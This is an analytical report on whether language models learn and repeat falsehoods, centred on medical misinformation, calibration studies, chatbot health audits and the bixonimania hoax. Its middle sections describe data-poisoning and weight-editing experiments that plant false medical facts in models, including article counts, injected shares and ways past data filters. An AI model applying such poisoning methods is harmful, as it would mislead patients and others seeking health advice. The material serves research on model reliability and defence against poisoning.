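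Kim and colleagues come closer to studying learned falsehoods, because they separate errors that persist across rewordings of a question from errors that disappear. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B trivia and other short factual questions, with up to 30 rewordings of each. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were persistent. When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and most of the other previously persistent errors became expressions of uncertainty.

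The drop is partly a result of the counting method, because a single "I don't know" among all the versions of a question removed an error from the persistent group. The drop still suggests that many persistent errors came from gaps in knowledge that the model could acknowledge when allowed to.

The remaining 4% were harder to detect. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50.4% of them, compared with 34.2% of the persistent errors when models were not allowed to express uncertainty. The detectors' performance varied widely, and those that used the model's internal activity did better on persistent errors than those that relied on its wording.

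If these models learned any falsehoods that they repeat without any sign of doubt, those errors are probably in this last group. But the group could equally consist of errors made by filling gaps in the models' knowledge the same way every time. Kim and colleagues attribute persistent errors to facts that were missing from the training data or not learned well enough. They did not check the training text for false statements, so their figures don't measure how often detectors miss learned falsehoods.

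### What calibration cannot fix

Liu and colleagues argue that calibration does not correct a model's wrong picture of the world. They are objecting to the view that hallucination is mainly a problem of confidence, and that most hallucinations would disappear if models declined to answer whenever they were unsure. They describe a program that is trying to complete a task on a web page but whose internal picture of the page leaves out the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated program might say that it isn't sure how to finish, which would avoid a false statement, but it would still fail at the task.

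Their example concerns something missing. A learned falsehood is worse, because a program that had learned that a non-existent button exists would have no uncertainty to report. It would state the falsehood and also fail at the task.

If the cake model were overconfident about baking, a developer could calibrate it by lowering its confidence on every baking question. It would still give 450°F as the oven temperature, and users would have no more reason to doubt the temperature than the amount of flour. The model could lower its confidence in the temperature alone only if some sign distinguished that answer from the others. Even a probe that researchers built to find such a sign often failed on the most plausible implanted claims.

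## How much false medical text changes a model's answers?

Slocum and colleagues gave a model tens of thousands of documents about a single false claim. Medical misinformation normally reaches a model in much smaller amounts, mixed with much more accurate text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models became more likely to make medical errors when misinformation replaced as little as 0.001% of their training text.

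### The poisoning experiment

The researchers worked with the Pile, the public text collection that GPT-J was trained on. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to the technology news site TechSpot, these topics are mentioned more than 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. The Pile includes research articles from the medical database PubMed, but *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that about 27.4% of the collection's medical concepts come from unmoderated web sources.

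The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write 150,000 false articles. They replaced some genuine text in copies of the Pile with false articles and trained six models, similar in design to GPT-3, on the altered copies. They trained a seventh model on the original text as a baseline. Medical experts then searched 5,400 generated passages for misinformation, according to Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that the experts did not know whether a passage came from a poisoned model.

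In the first tests, misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text. Kowatek reports the 0.5% as a share of the whole dataset, while TechSpot reports it as a share of the text about the chosen field. TechSpot's version seems more likely, because 1% of the mentions in one field would be roughly 47,000, which is close to a third of the 150,000 articles. The poisoned models wrote that covid-19 vaccines and antidepressants are ineffective, and that metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, can also treat asthma.

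The models trained on false articles also produced more harmful text about medical subjects that the articles had not targeted, so they were probably not repeating those errors from the articles. Tian and Rizoiu saw something similar when they trained models on false statements about capital cities. In their test, a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, based only on the model's yes-or-no answers. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the rule picked the right city 88.1% of the time after training on true statements and 61.7% after training on false ones. Picking the false city planted in training accounts for only about 10 of the 26 points lost. False text may therefore make a model less reliable in ways other than repeating a learned falsehood.

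### What the 4.8% figure means

In the tests with the least misinformation, all the false text was about vaccines. When it made up 0.01% of the training text, over 10% of the answers contained wrong information, and at 0.001%, over 7% were harmful, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. The 0.001% share amounts to 2,000 articles, or one million of 100 billion tokens. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the researchers describing the effect as a "4.8 percent increase in harmful content".

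This could mean a rise of 4.8 percentage points in the share of harmful answers, for example from 2.4% to 7.2%, or a relative rise of 4.8%, for example from 6.9% to 7.2%. The first reading is more likely given the reported P value. Carew, who summarised the study for physicians, gives it as 0.038, which means that if the false articles had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. In a simple comparison of two models, a rise from 6.9% to 7.2% would give that P value only if experts judged about 50,000 answers from each model. A rise from 2.4% to 7.2% would need fewer than 200. If the 7% figure comes from the same comparison, the false articles roughly tripled the number of harmful answers.

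The result is less certain than headlines suggest. Its P value of 0.038 is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. It also relies on a single baseline model, and two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. Tian and Rizoiu allowed for such differences by training a second model on true statements and measuring how often the two truthful models disagreed. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the prompts as adversarial, so the 7% does not estimate how often a patient asking an ordinary question would get a harmful answer.

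### A small share of the whole, a large share of one topic

A tiny part of a training set can be most of what the set contains about a rare disease. If *F* documents make a false claim about a topic and *T* documents give the truth, then

$$\text{false share of the topic} = \frac{F}{F+T}$$

The 60 topics in the experiment averaged about 233,000 mentions each. The table compares a topic with that many mentions to less common ones, counting each mention as one document. The numbers in the other rows are invented.

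| Accurate documents on the topic | False share with 2,000 false documents | False share with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 233,000 | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 20,000 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 80% | 9% |
| 20 | 99% | 71% |

In every row, the 2,000 false documents make up 0.001% of the training set. A model whose answers matched these shares would nearly always be right about the common topic and usually wrong about a disease with 500 accurate documents. If only 20 accurate documents described a drug, 50 false ones would be enough to make the model usually wrong about it.

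*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compares debunked medical claims in language models' answers with the documents those models learned from. For OLMo and Alpaca, the tendency to make unsupported claims correlated more strongly with the proportion of documents supporting them than with the raw number. This suggests that the proportion matters more, though a correlation can't show that the documents caused the answers. The wording of the question also made a difference. When asked whether there is any evidence that vaccines contain microchips, every model denied it. When asked *how* vaccines contain microchips, Alpaca and another model, Flan T5, produced technical-sounding explanations, even though both had answered the first question correctly.

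The calculation may also exaggerate the danger for very rare topics, because a model might learn almost nothing from 70 documents. Slocum and colleagues typically needed at least 2,000 documents to implant a claim, although their model had often learned the opposite first. A model that has learned neither the truth nor the falsehood may make up an answer. Errors about rare diseases are therefore likely to come from either false text or missing facts, and it is hard to tell which.

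### Why standard tests did not reveal the damage

The poisoned models did about as well as the baseline on all five medical benchmarks that Alber and colleagues tried. This is not very surprising, because the benchmarks measure how much medicine a model knows overall, and poisoning on this scale barely changes that. If ten of the 1,000 questions on a medical exam concerned vaccines, a model that got all ten wrong because of false training text would lose at most one percentage point. For a model that normally scores 70%, that is less than the random error in its measured score, about 1.4 points. Alber and colleagues propose a safeguard that instead checks each answer against a database of medical relationships.

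Tian and Rizoiu show that a benchmark can also overstate the harm done by false training data. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on false statements about the spleen and tested it on 14,042 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Its score fell by 8.0 points, but a copy trained on matching true statements lost only 0.2 points less. Further training had made both copies forget things, and the false content added almost nothing to the drop.

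Even a direct question about the planted fact can give an incomplete picture, because the same false text can appear to have a large or fairly small effect depending on how researchers measure it. After training on 1,000 false statements about each capital, the eight models in Tian and Rizoiu's main experiment preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. In the game, however, the false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training.

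They also trained a model on real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson over the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. In fact, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and only 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. After this training, 15 of 36 summaries, opinions and briefings mentioned arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so an automatic search for that number would have missed the other eight. Alber and colleagues' human reviewers could, in principle, have caught such errors.

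### Facts edited into the weights

In an earlier experiment, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) put false medical facts into models without any false training text, by directly changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. Previous research suggested that some layers of a language model work like a lookup table, in which the internal pattern for "insulin" retrieves a pattern for what insulin treats. The researchers altered one such layer so that a chosen subject retrieved a false association.

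The researchers tested edits based on 1,025 false facts. For example, they had the model complete a sentence about what insulin treats and compared the probabilities of "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar, the right answer) and "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar). Across the test set, the edits lowered the average probability of the right completion and greatly raised that of the wrong one, and the same happened when the researchers rephrased the sentences. The edits also affected other text the models wrote. After one edit, GPT-J consistently described nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. In a separate test on questions adapted from the US medical licensing exam, an edited version of Llama 3 8B gave a different answer from the original model 36% of the time.

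The edits had almost no effect on the models' general ability. *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023), the preprint of this work, reports that a model with 6 billion weights predicted medical text exactly as well after the edits as before. That measure averages over a large amount of text, so one false fact would hardly change it, just as one would hardly change an exam score.

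Editing a model's weights is quite different from training it on text. The editor chooses a fact to change and calculates the weights that will change it, so accurate documents don't counteract the false fact, and the model can't discount it as coming from an unreliable source. Han and colleagues compared their edits with further training on the false statements, which they consider closer to data poisoning, and the edits worked better on every measure they used. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can hold a false medical fact and use it elsewhere, but not how much false text it would take to teach the model that fact.

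### Whether the models were confident

None of these experiments tested whether the models could recognise their medical errors. Alber and colleagues reported counts of harmful passages but no measure of how sure the models were of them. Kowatek describes the false statements about vaccines and antidepressants as unequivocal, which refers only to their tone. Han and colleagues recorded the probabilities of right and wrong completions but did not check whether an edited model was less sure of its false answers than of its true ones.

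Alber, a medical student, explained the danger partly by saying that he generally knows when he doesn't know something and that language models can't do this. His experiment doesn't support that explanation, and Kadavath and colleagues' results partly contradict it. The explanation also seems to describe a different problem, since a model that has learned a false claim about vaccines has an answer, but a wrong one. To test the explanation, researchers would have to ask the poisoned and baseline models the same questions and compare their confidence in harmful and harmless answers.

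A model's confidence might reveal partial damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained a very small model, with half a billion weights, on 500 false statements about each capital. In direct tests, it still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but by much less than before. On a scale where 0% means complete preference for the true capital and 50% means a tie, the average for those cases rose from almost 0% to about 46%. A doctor who saw only the model's answers in those cases, and not its probabilities, would not have noticed any change.

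### From small experiments to the models of 2026

Alber and colleagues estimated that it would take 40,000 false articles to match their smallest proportion of false text in LLaMA 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. This is the 2,000 articles from their own experiment multiplied by 20, because LLaMA 2 had 20 times as much training text. They did not train a model to test this estimate. NYU Langone, their institution, says the simulation put misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the other accounts agree that the researchers trained their own models.

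The estimate assumes that the effect depends on the share of false text. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They did not test whether such documents could teach models false facts.

The simulation also put the false articles straight into the training set, whereas real web pages must first pass developers' filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier research for ignoring this step and introduce a way to estimate how much planted text gets through. They conclude that outsiders could still get text into pretraining data by adding it to websites.

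Post-training might remove some of the damage. Alber and colleagues tried instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following instructions, but according to Kowatek it did not help. Their models were far less developed than commercial assistants, though, which go through much more extensive post-training. Tian and Rizoiu changed the answers of ready-made assistants with up to 48 billion weights, but they introduced the false text after the developers' post-training. Their experiment therefore can't show whether post-training would have removed a falsehood learned during pretraining.

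## Can models judge their own medical answers?

When asked how sure they were of a medical answer, older language models reported nearly the same confidence whether the answer was right or wrong. Newer models are better at telling the two apart, at least on exam questions, but they still report high confidence in many of their wrong answers.

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions from licensing exams in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. Only 655 of the 1,965 questions were original, and the rest were rewordings by GPT-4. For each question, a model had to divide 100% confidence among the four options.

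The models reported an average confidence of 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. (Averaging the published figures for each model gives 74.4% and 72.8% instead, but the gap is about the same.) These are the results for six of the models, in percentages:

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
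| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 64.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0 | 84.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0 | 74.4 | 76.4 |

More accurate models showed a slightly larger gap between their confidence in right answers and their confidence in wrong ones. The gap averaged 3.1 points among the six stronger models and 0.1 points among the six weaker ones. But GPT-4 had a smaller gap than the less accurate Llama 3 70B, and four models were on average a little more confident when they were wrong.

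Overall confidence varied more with accuracy. GPT-3.5 was about 82% confident but got only 49% of answers right, while GPT-4o was underconfident, with 63% confidence and 74% accuracy. A doctor still could not have used GPT-4o's confidence to decide which answers to check, because its confidence in right and wrong answers differed by only about 5 percentage points.

### The probabilities behind the answer

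The probability a model computes for its answer is a much better indicator of whether the answer is correct than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two in nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.71 to 0.87 for the probability of the chosen letter. Both measures worked better in more accurate models, and GPT-4o had the highest AUROC on each.

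GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right and about 277 wrong. At the best cut-off, its computed probabilities would have flagged about 241 of the errors, along with about 471 right answers. A doctor would have had to recheck 28% of the answers to catch 87% of the mistakes. That might be worthwhile, although the researchers chose the cut-off using the same questions, so it would probably work a little less well on new ones.

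The method suits multiple-choice exams because the whole answer is one letter. A chatbot's advice to a patient may run to several paragraphs, and no single token in it contains the medical claim. Some developers also keep these probabilities private, which is why the researchers left out Claude and Gemini.

Stated confidence is easier to get, but it has been misleading in other medical tasks too. Savage and colleagues found that it can overestimate how reliable a model is at diagnosis and choosing treatments (cited in Nazzal, 2026, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*).

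### Newer models on exam questions

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on MedMCQA, a collection of questions in the style of Indian medical exams. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered each question and explained its answer, then rated its certainty from 0 to 100 in a separate request.

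| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 0.092 |

Boie and colleagues conclude that larger models generally have better self-knowledge. The table measures calibration rather than discrimination, so it doesn't establish that. GPT-5's accuracy varied between specialties with a standard deviation of only 4.3 points, so it could have cut its average calibration error to about 0.043 or less by reporting 91% confidence in every answer.

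They also wrongly infer from a calibration error of 0.10 that at least one in ten decisions is confidently wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time but reports only 80% confidence has the same calibration error because it is underconfident.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found the same difference between calibration and usefulness in two open models. Both were strongly overconfident, and adjusting a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme removed most of the calibration error. But letting the models skip the questions they were least sure of substantially improved results only for the more accurate model.

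*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) provides better evidence of progress. It measured discrimination directly on 1,373 medical questions. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, got 56.4% right with an AUROC of 0.58. GPT-5.5 got 84.9% right with an AUROC of 0.82, so its stated confidence was about as informative as the computed probabilities of the best older models. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was still high. The two models differ in both size and age, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

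Progress with text may not extend to images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of open models on questions about medical images and found them all overconfident, regardless of size.

### When the right answer is missing

Ordinary exam questions always include the right answer among the options, but there is no such guarantee when a patient asks a question. Griot and colleagues addressed this with MetaMedQA, a set of medical questions that includes some with the answer missing and some that are unanswerable. According to Nazzal, they found that models could do well on the standard questions and still fail to recognise missing answers, unanswerable questions or gaps in their own knowledge. They concluded that the models lacked the metacognition, or ability to judge their own thinking, needed for reliable medical reasoning.

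*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* uses 1,373 questions from the same test. GPT-4.1 nano recognised 19.1% of the missing answers and 25.9% of the unanswerable questions, while GPT-5.5 recognised 67.8% and 56.2%. Griot and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too strong for newer models, but the results are not reassuring, because GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise about a third of the missing answers and 44% of the unanswerable questions.

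Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, ran a similar test with 500 MedMCQA questions. They replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted any other choice as an error. Their main measure was the unsafe confident error rate, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly with stated confidence above a threshold, here 80%. For example, if a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and its confidence is above the threshold for 15 of them, its rate is 15%.

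The table gives percentages of all questions:

| Model | Wrong, original questions | Confidently wrong, original | Wrong, right option removed | Confidently wrong, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 3.4 | 80.8 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.6 | 18.0 | 61.8 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4 | 24.8 | 63.2 | 42.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.2 | 49.8 | 76.2 | 76.0 |

They also tested Llama 3 8B, but its published results can't be right, because they include more confident errors than errors.

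When the correct option was removed, GPT-5 chose a wrong option more often than any other model in the table, but it was confident in far fewer of its wrong answers. Its average confidence fell from 80.9% to 69.1%, so the model did respond to the missing answer, even though it rarely abstained.

The unsafe confident error rate rose for every model, mainly because removing the right answers made errors much more common. The share of errors that were made confidently rose only slightly for GPT-5, from about 20% to 23%, and fell for GPT-4o, from 83% to 69%.

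The wording of the replacement option may also have made models less likely to abstain. For example, a model might correctly identify the nerve that supplies a certain muscle and detect that it isn't among the options. "Insufficient information" would then be false, since the question contains all the information needed to answer it. "None of these" would have been a fairer test, although base models chose even that option too rarely in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments.

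In another version, Tahermazandarani and colleagues kept the right answer and added a warning that the clinical information might be incomplete. With the strongest warning, GPT-4o's confident errors fell from 18.0% to 13.0% of questions, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 24.8% to 16.2%. Average confidence changed little, however, and the researchers say that such warnings don't meaningfully improve models' behaviour. The warning was misleading because they had not removed any information, so a model that ignored it and answered confidently could have been behaving sensibly.

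### When the evidence is missing

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini find and delete the details needed to answer questions from two medical exam collections. They tested models with and without an option to abstain.

The study measured uncertainty with conformal prediction. This method uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off score, so that the options above it include the right answer at least 90% of the time. A model is confident if only one option scores above the cut-off and very unsure if four do.

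Deleting essential details made the models only a little less certain. Adding an option to abstain had a much larger effect, even when the question was complete. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. Some of the effect of the new option could arise because a model has one more answer to spread its probability across. But the small effect of the deletions is a bad sign in medicine, where a doctor who hasn't seen a test result should be less sure of the diagnosis.

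Nazzal found GPT-4.1 nano more sensitive to evidence. He wrote 45 short descriptions of invented patients whose memory problems could be due to Alzheimer-type decline or depression, and varied how strongly the details favoured one cause. The model's average confidence was 85% when the evidence was strong and clear, and 64% when it was evenly balanced and important details were missing. The model requested more information whenever the evidence was balanced.

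The model's AUROC was 0.88, but this score rests on only seven errors in the 108 trials that had a right answer. Nazzal presented each description in three formats, and the seven errors came from at most five descriptions. In the hardest condition, which mixed moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline with signs of depression, the model got four of nine answers right, and its average confidence was 73%. The same model's AUROC on MetaMedQA was 0.58.

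Training can make models' confidence follow the evidence more closely. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) describes training four models to match their confidence before answering to their chance of being right, given the information available so far. The training improved a combined measure of calibration and discrimination for every model on two sets of diagnosis questions. Models' weak response to missing details therefore seems to result at least partly from how developers train them.

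### Outside the exam

In real medical work, even defining a right answer is harder. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) points out that open-ended clinical answers vary in detail and are often partly correct. If a patient has bacterial pneumonia and a model answers "pneumonia" with 80% confidence, a researcher has to decide how correct the answer is before judging whether that confidence was appropriate.

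The available results are mostly worse than those from exams. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* assessed explanations that models wrote for patients. The highest correlation between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.124, close to zero. The models presented 88.4% of their most serious errors with high confidence, though this share varied considerably between models, at 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93.8% for GPT-4o mini.

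*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* tested three models on finding fractures in children's wrist X-rays. Gemini 1.5 Pro reported exactly 90% confidence for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence averaged 79.0% when it was right and 79.2% when it was wrong, and GPT-4o was more confident when it was wrong. The models were poor at finding fractures, so they had little basis for judging their answers.

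The models in both studies are old by 2026 standards. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) used newer ones, but tested the consistency of their answers on only two cases. It gave each case to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 500 times. With a basic prompt, the models almost always gave the same diagnosis for a patient with a viral throat infection. For a patient with heart disease, GPT-5.5 gave 5 different diagnoses, Claude Opus 4.8 gave 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 15, and the differences were not just in wording.

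A system that guided the models with medical knowledge made their answers much more consistent. With this system, GPT-5.5 gave the same diagnosis for the heart patient all 500 times. If that diagnosis was wrong, the system had removed the disagreement between answers that might have warned a doctor.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the most realistic test of recent systems, contains 750 cases built from real hospital records with identifying details removed. Each case includes a question about what happened, such as whether staff followed a protocol. A system has to search the record and the relevant policies, then answer yes or no, or say that data is missing or that the case is medically ambiguous.

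The best of 16 systems got 76.1% of the cases right. Every system gave a yes or no to some cases it should have deferred, and did so more often than it deferred cases with a definite answer. This fits the exam results, but failing to defer doesn't always mean that a system failed to recognise its own error. It might have overlooked a conflicting note in the record and correctly judged the evidence it did find. The reference answers are also imperfect, because several models produced them by applying rules written by clinicians, and clinicians checked only a sample.

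Accuracy itself remains a problem in diagnosis. Science Media Centre España's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* reports a study in which 21 models still showed limited reasoning at the first stage, when a doctor works out what might be wrong. Exam questions usually skip that stage by listing the possible diagnoses.

### Are doctors any better?

The closest comparison between models' confidence and doctors' is *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026). Three models and a panel of dermatologists judged photographs that patients had taken of their skin, and rated their confidence in each possible diagnosis on a five-point scale.

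Across 318 cases, the models' confidence in all their suggested diagnoses averaged 3.0 to 3.2, compared with 2.65 for the dermatologists. The models' confidence in their first choice averaged 4.1 to 4.2 and hardly changed between cases, whether or not the dermatologists found them difficult. A clinic that referred patients to a doctor only when a model reported low confidence would therefore fail to refer many of the cases that doctors found hard.

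Skin had the lowest calibration error of the 20 specialties in Boie and colleagues' exam questions, at 0.041. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that good calibration on written questions about skin disease is a poor predictor of how a model will judge a photograph.

The study doesn't show that the dermatologists were well calibrated, because it counted a model's diagnosis as right if it agreed with theirs and had no independent check on their accuracy. Their lower confidence could mean that they recognised their limits or that they were underconfident. A fair comparison would need cases with a confirmed diagnosis, by biopsy for example, and confidence ratings from both doctors and models. Laypeople's confidence didn't help identify their errors on Cash and colleagues' trivia questions, but doctors working in their own specialty may well do better.

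### Where the wrong answers came from

None of these medical studies traced a model's wrong answers to false statements in its training text. They are evidence about whether models recognise their errors, but not about whether failing to do so makes models repeat falsehoods. In the tests with a missing answer, the researchers caused most of the errors by removing the best option, and a model that then picked the second-best one need not have learned anything false.

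Omar and colleagues suggest that models may be more confident about topics that their training text discusses often, whether or not the answers are clinically accurate, but they did not test this. Boie and colleagues' results by specialty can't confirm or rule this out either. Calibration was worst in social and preventive medicine, where models were systematically overconfident. Widespread or outdated health claims in the training text could explain that, but so could harder questions or answer keys that depend on opinion.

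About 36 of GPT-4o's 277 wrong answers on the US licensing exam had computed probabilities above the best cut-off, which rounds to 100%. If models fail to recognise the falsehoods they have learned, errors caused by those falsehoods should be concentrated in this group. But a mistaken answer key or a misread question could also produce a confident error, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data. Researchers could run the same test on an open model with searchable training text and check whether its most confident medical errors match false claims in that text more often than its hesitant ones do.

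## Does false training text reach people who ask about health?

People who ask chatbots about their health sometimes get false answers, but researchers can rarely show that the falsehoods came from training text. Alber and colleagues' poisoning experiment shows only that false training text can cause false answers. A false claim could also come from a web page the chatbot has just fetched or from the user's question, or the model could have made it up. The best-known case involves an invented disease called bixonimania, and the dates suggest that at least one chatbot first found it through web search. Models are more likely to have learned old medical myths about race from training text.

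### An audit of five free chatbots

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and six colleagues asked five free chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated every answer, and *BMJ Open* published the results in April 2026. According to Rediff, 49.6% of the answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

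An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional advice to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The raters also looked for false balance, which means presenting scientific and unscientific claims as equals. An answer could therefore be problematic even if it contained no false statements.

Half of the questions were open-ended and typically asked for a list. The others were closed and often had one correct answer. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the publisher's announcement, gives enough figures to work out how the ratings differed:

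| Type of question | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 51 | 34 | 40 |
| Closed | 75 | 41 | 9 |

In the audit, 32% of answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed questions. Part of the reason may be that a list gives a chatbot more chances to make a mistake. If each item in a list of five had a 7% chance of being highly problematic, about 30% of lists would contain at least one such item, which is close to the 32% in the audit.

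The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. ScienceAlert gives the example "Which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer?", which assumes that some can. A chatbot that names a few clinics may simply be going along with that assumption, as in the Tylenol request that Chen and colleagues used. It might still answer correctly if asked whether such clinics cure cancer.

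Some of the errors were almost certainly confabulations. When the researchers asked for ten scientific references, no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts, and some of the papers they cited did not exist.

False training text could explain why the chatbots did worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and best on vaccines and cancer, since the web is full of conflicting advice about diet and fitness. But the scientific evidence on those subjects is also thinner, which makes them harder to answer well, and developers have probably put more work into vaccine misinformation. The researchers blame training, because chatbots by default don't look up current information and have learned partly from forums and social media. They could not confirm this for any particular answer, since the companies don't publish their training text.

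The chatbots wrote confidently, gave few caveats and declined to answer only two of the 250 questions, but this is evidence only about their tone. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

The two accounts disagree about Grok. BMJ Group says that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic, while ScienceAlert says that 58% were problematic to any degree. ScienceAlert is probably right, because BMJ Group's figure would leave only 20 highly problematic answers among the other four chatbots, and BMJ Group also says that answer quality did not differ significantly among the five.

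All of these chatbots are old, and studies of newer ones give mixed results. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) asked four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination in March 2026, and accuracy ranged from 86% for ChatGPT to 98% for Gemini. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury contained inaccurate or misleading information, but none was potentially harmful. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* found potentially harmful content in answers about vegetarian and vegan nutrition from all five chatbots it tested.

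Chatbots also still fabricate references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. The studies asked about different subjects and counted different things, so their error rates don't measure how much chatbots have improved since the audit.

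### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania in 2024 to see whether false medical text would get into language models. The disease supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people exposed to blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team posted two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, a website for research that has not been peer reviewed. The papers were full of jokes, such as thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and at least one contained an explicit statement that it was made up. Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity all described the disease as real.

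It is tempting to conclude that the models learned the disease from the papers and were too credulous to notice the jokes. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) tells the story this way, with the paper coming out on 15 March 2024 and Copilot repeating its claims on 13 April. But Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first paper to 26 April. The preprint server's own record dates the second, *Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictional Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, to 6 May. The order of events therefore seems to have been:

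| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Blog posts introduce bixonimania |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot describes it as a real, fairly rare condition |
| 26 April 2024 | The first fake paper appears |
| 6 May 2024 | The second fake paper appears |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT gives contradictory answers about it |
| April 2026 | *Nature* reports the hoax, and the server withdraws the second paper |
| May 2026 | ChatGPT does not recognise the name |

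Copilot gave its answer before either paper was online, so its source can only have been the blog posts. The answer therefore can't have resulted from a failure to recognise the jokes in the papers.

The blog posts were at most six weeks old at the time. Developers normally take far longer than that to collect text, train a model on it, test the model and release it. A search engine can find a new page within days. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, so web search is a much more likely explanation than training.

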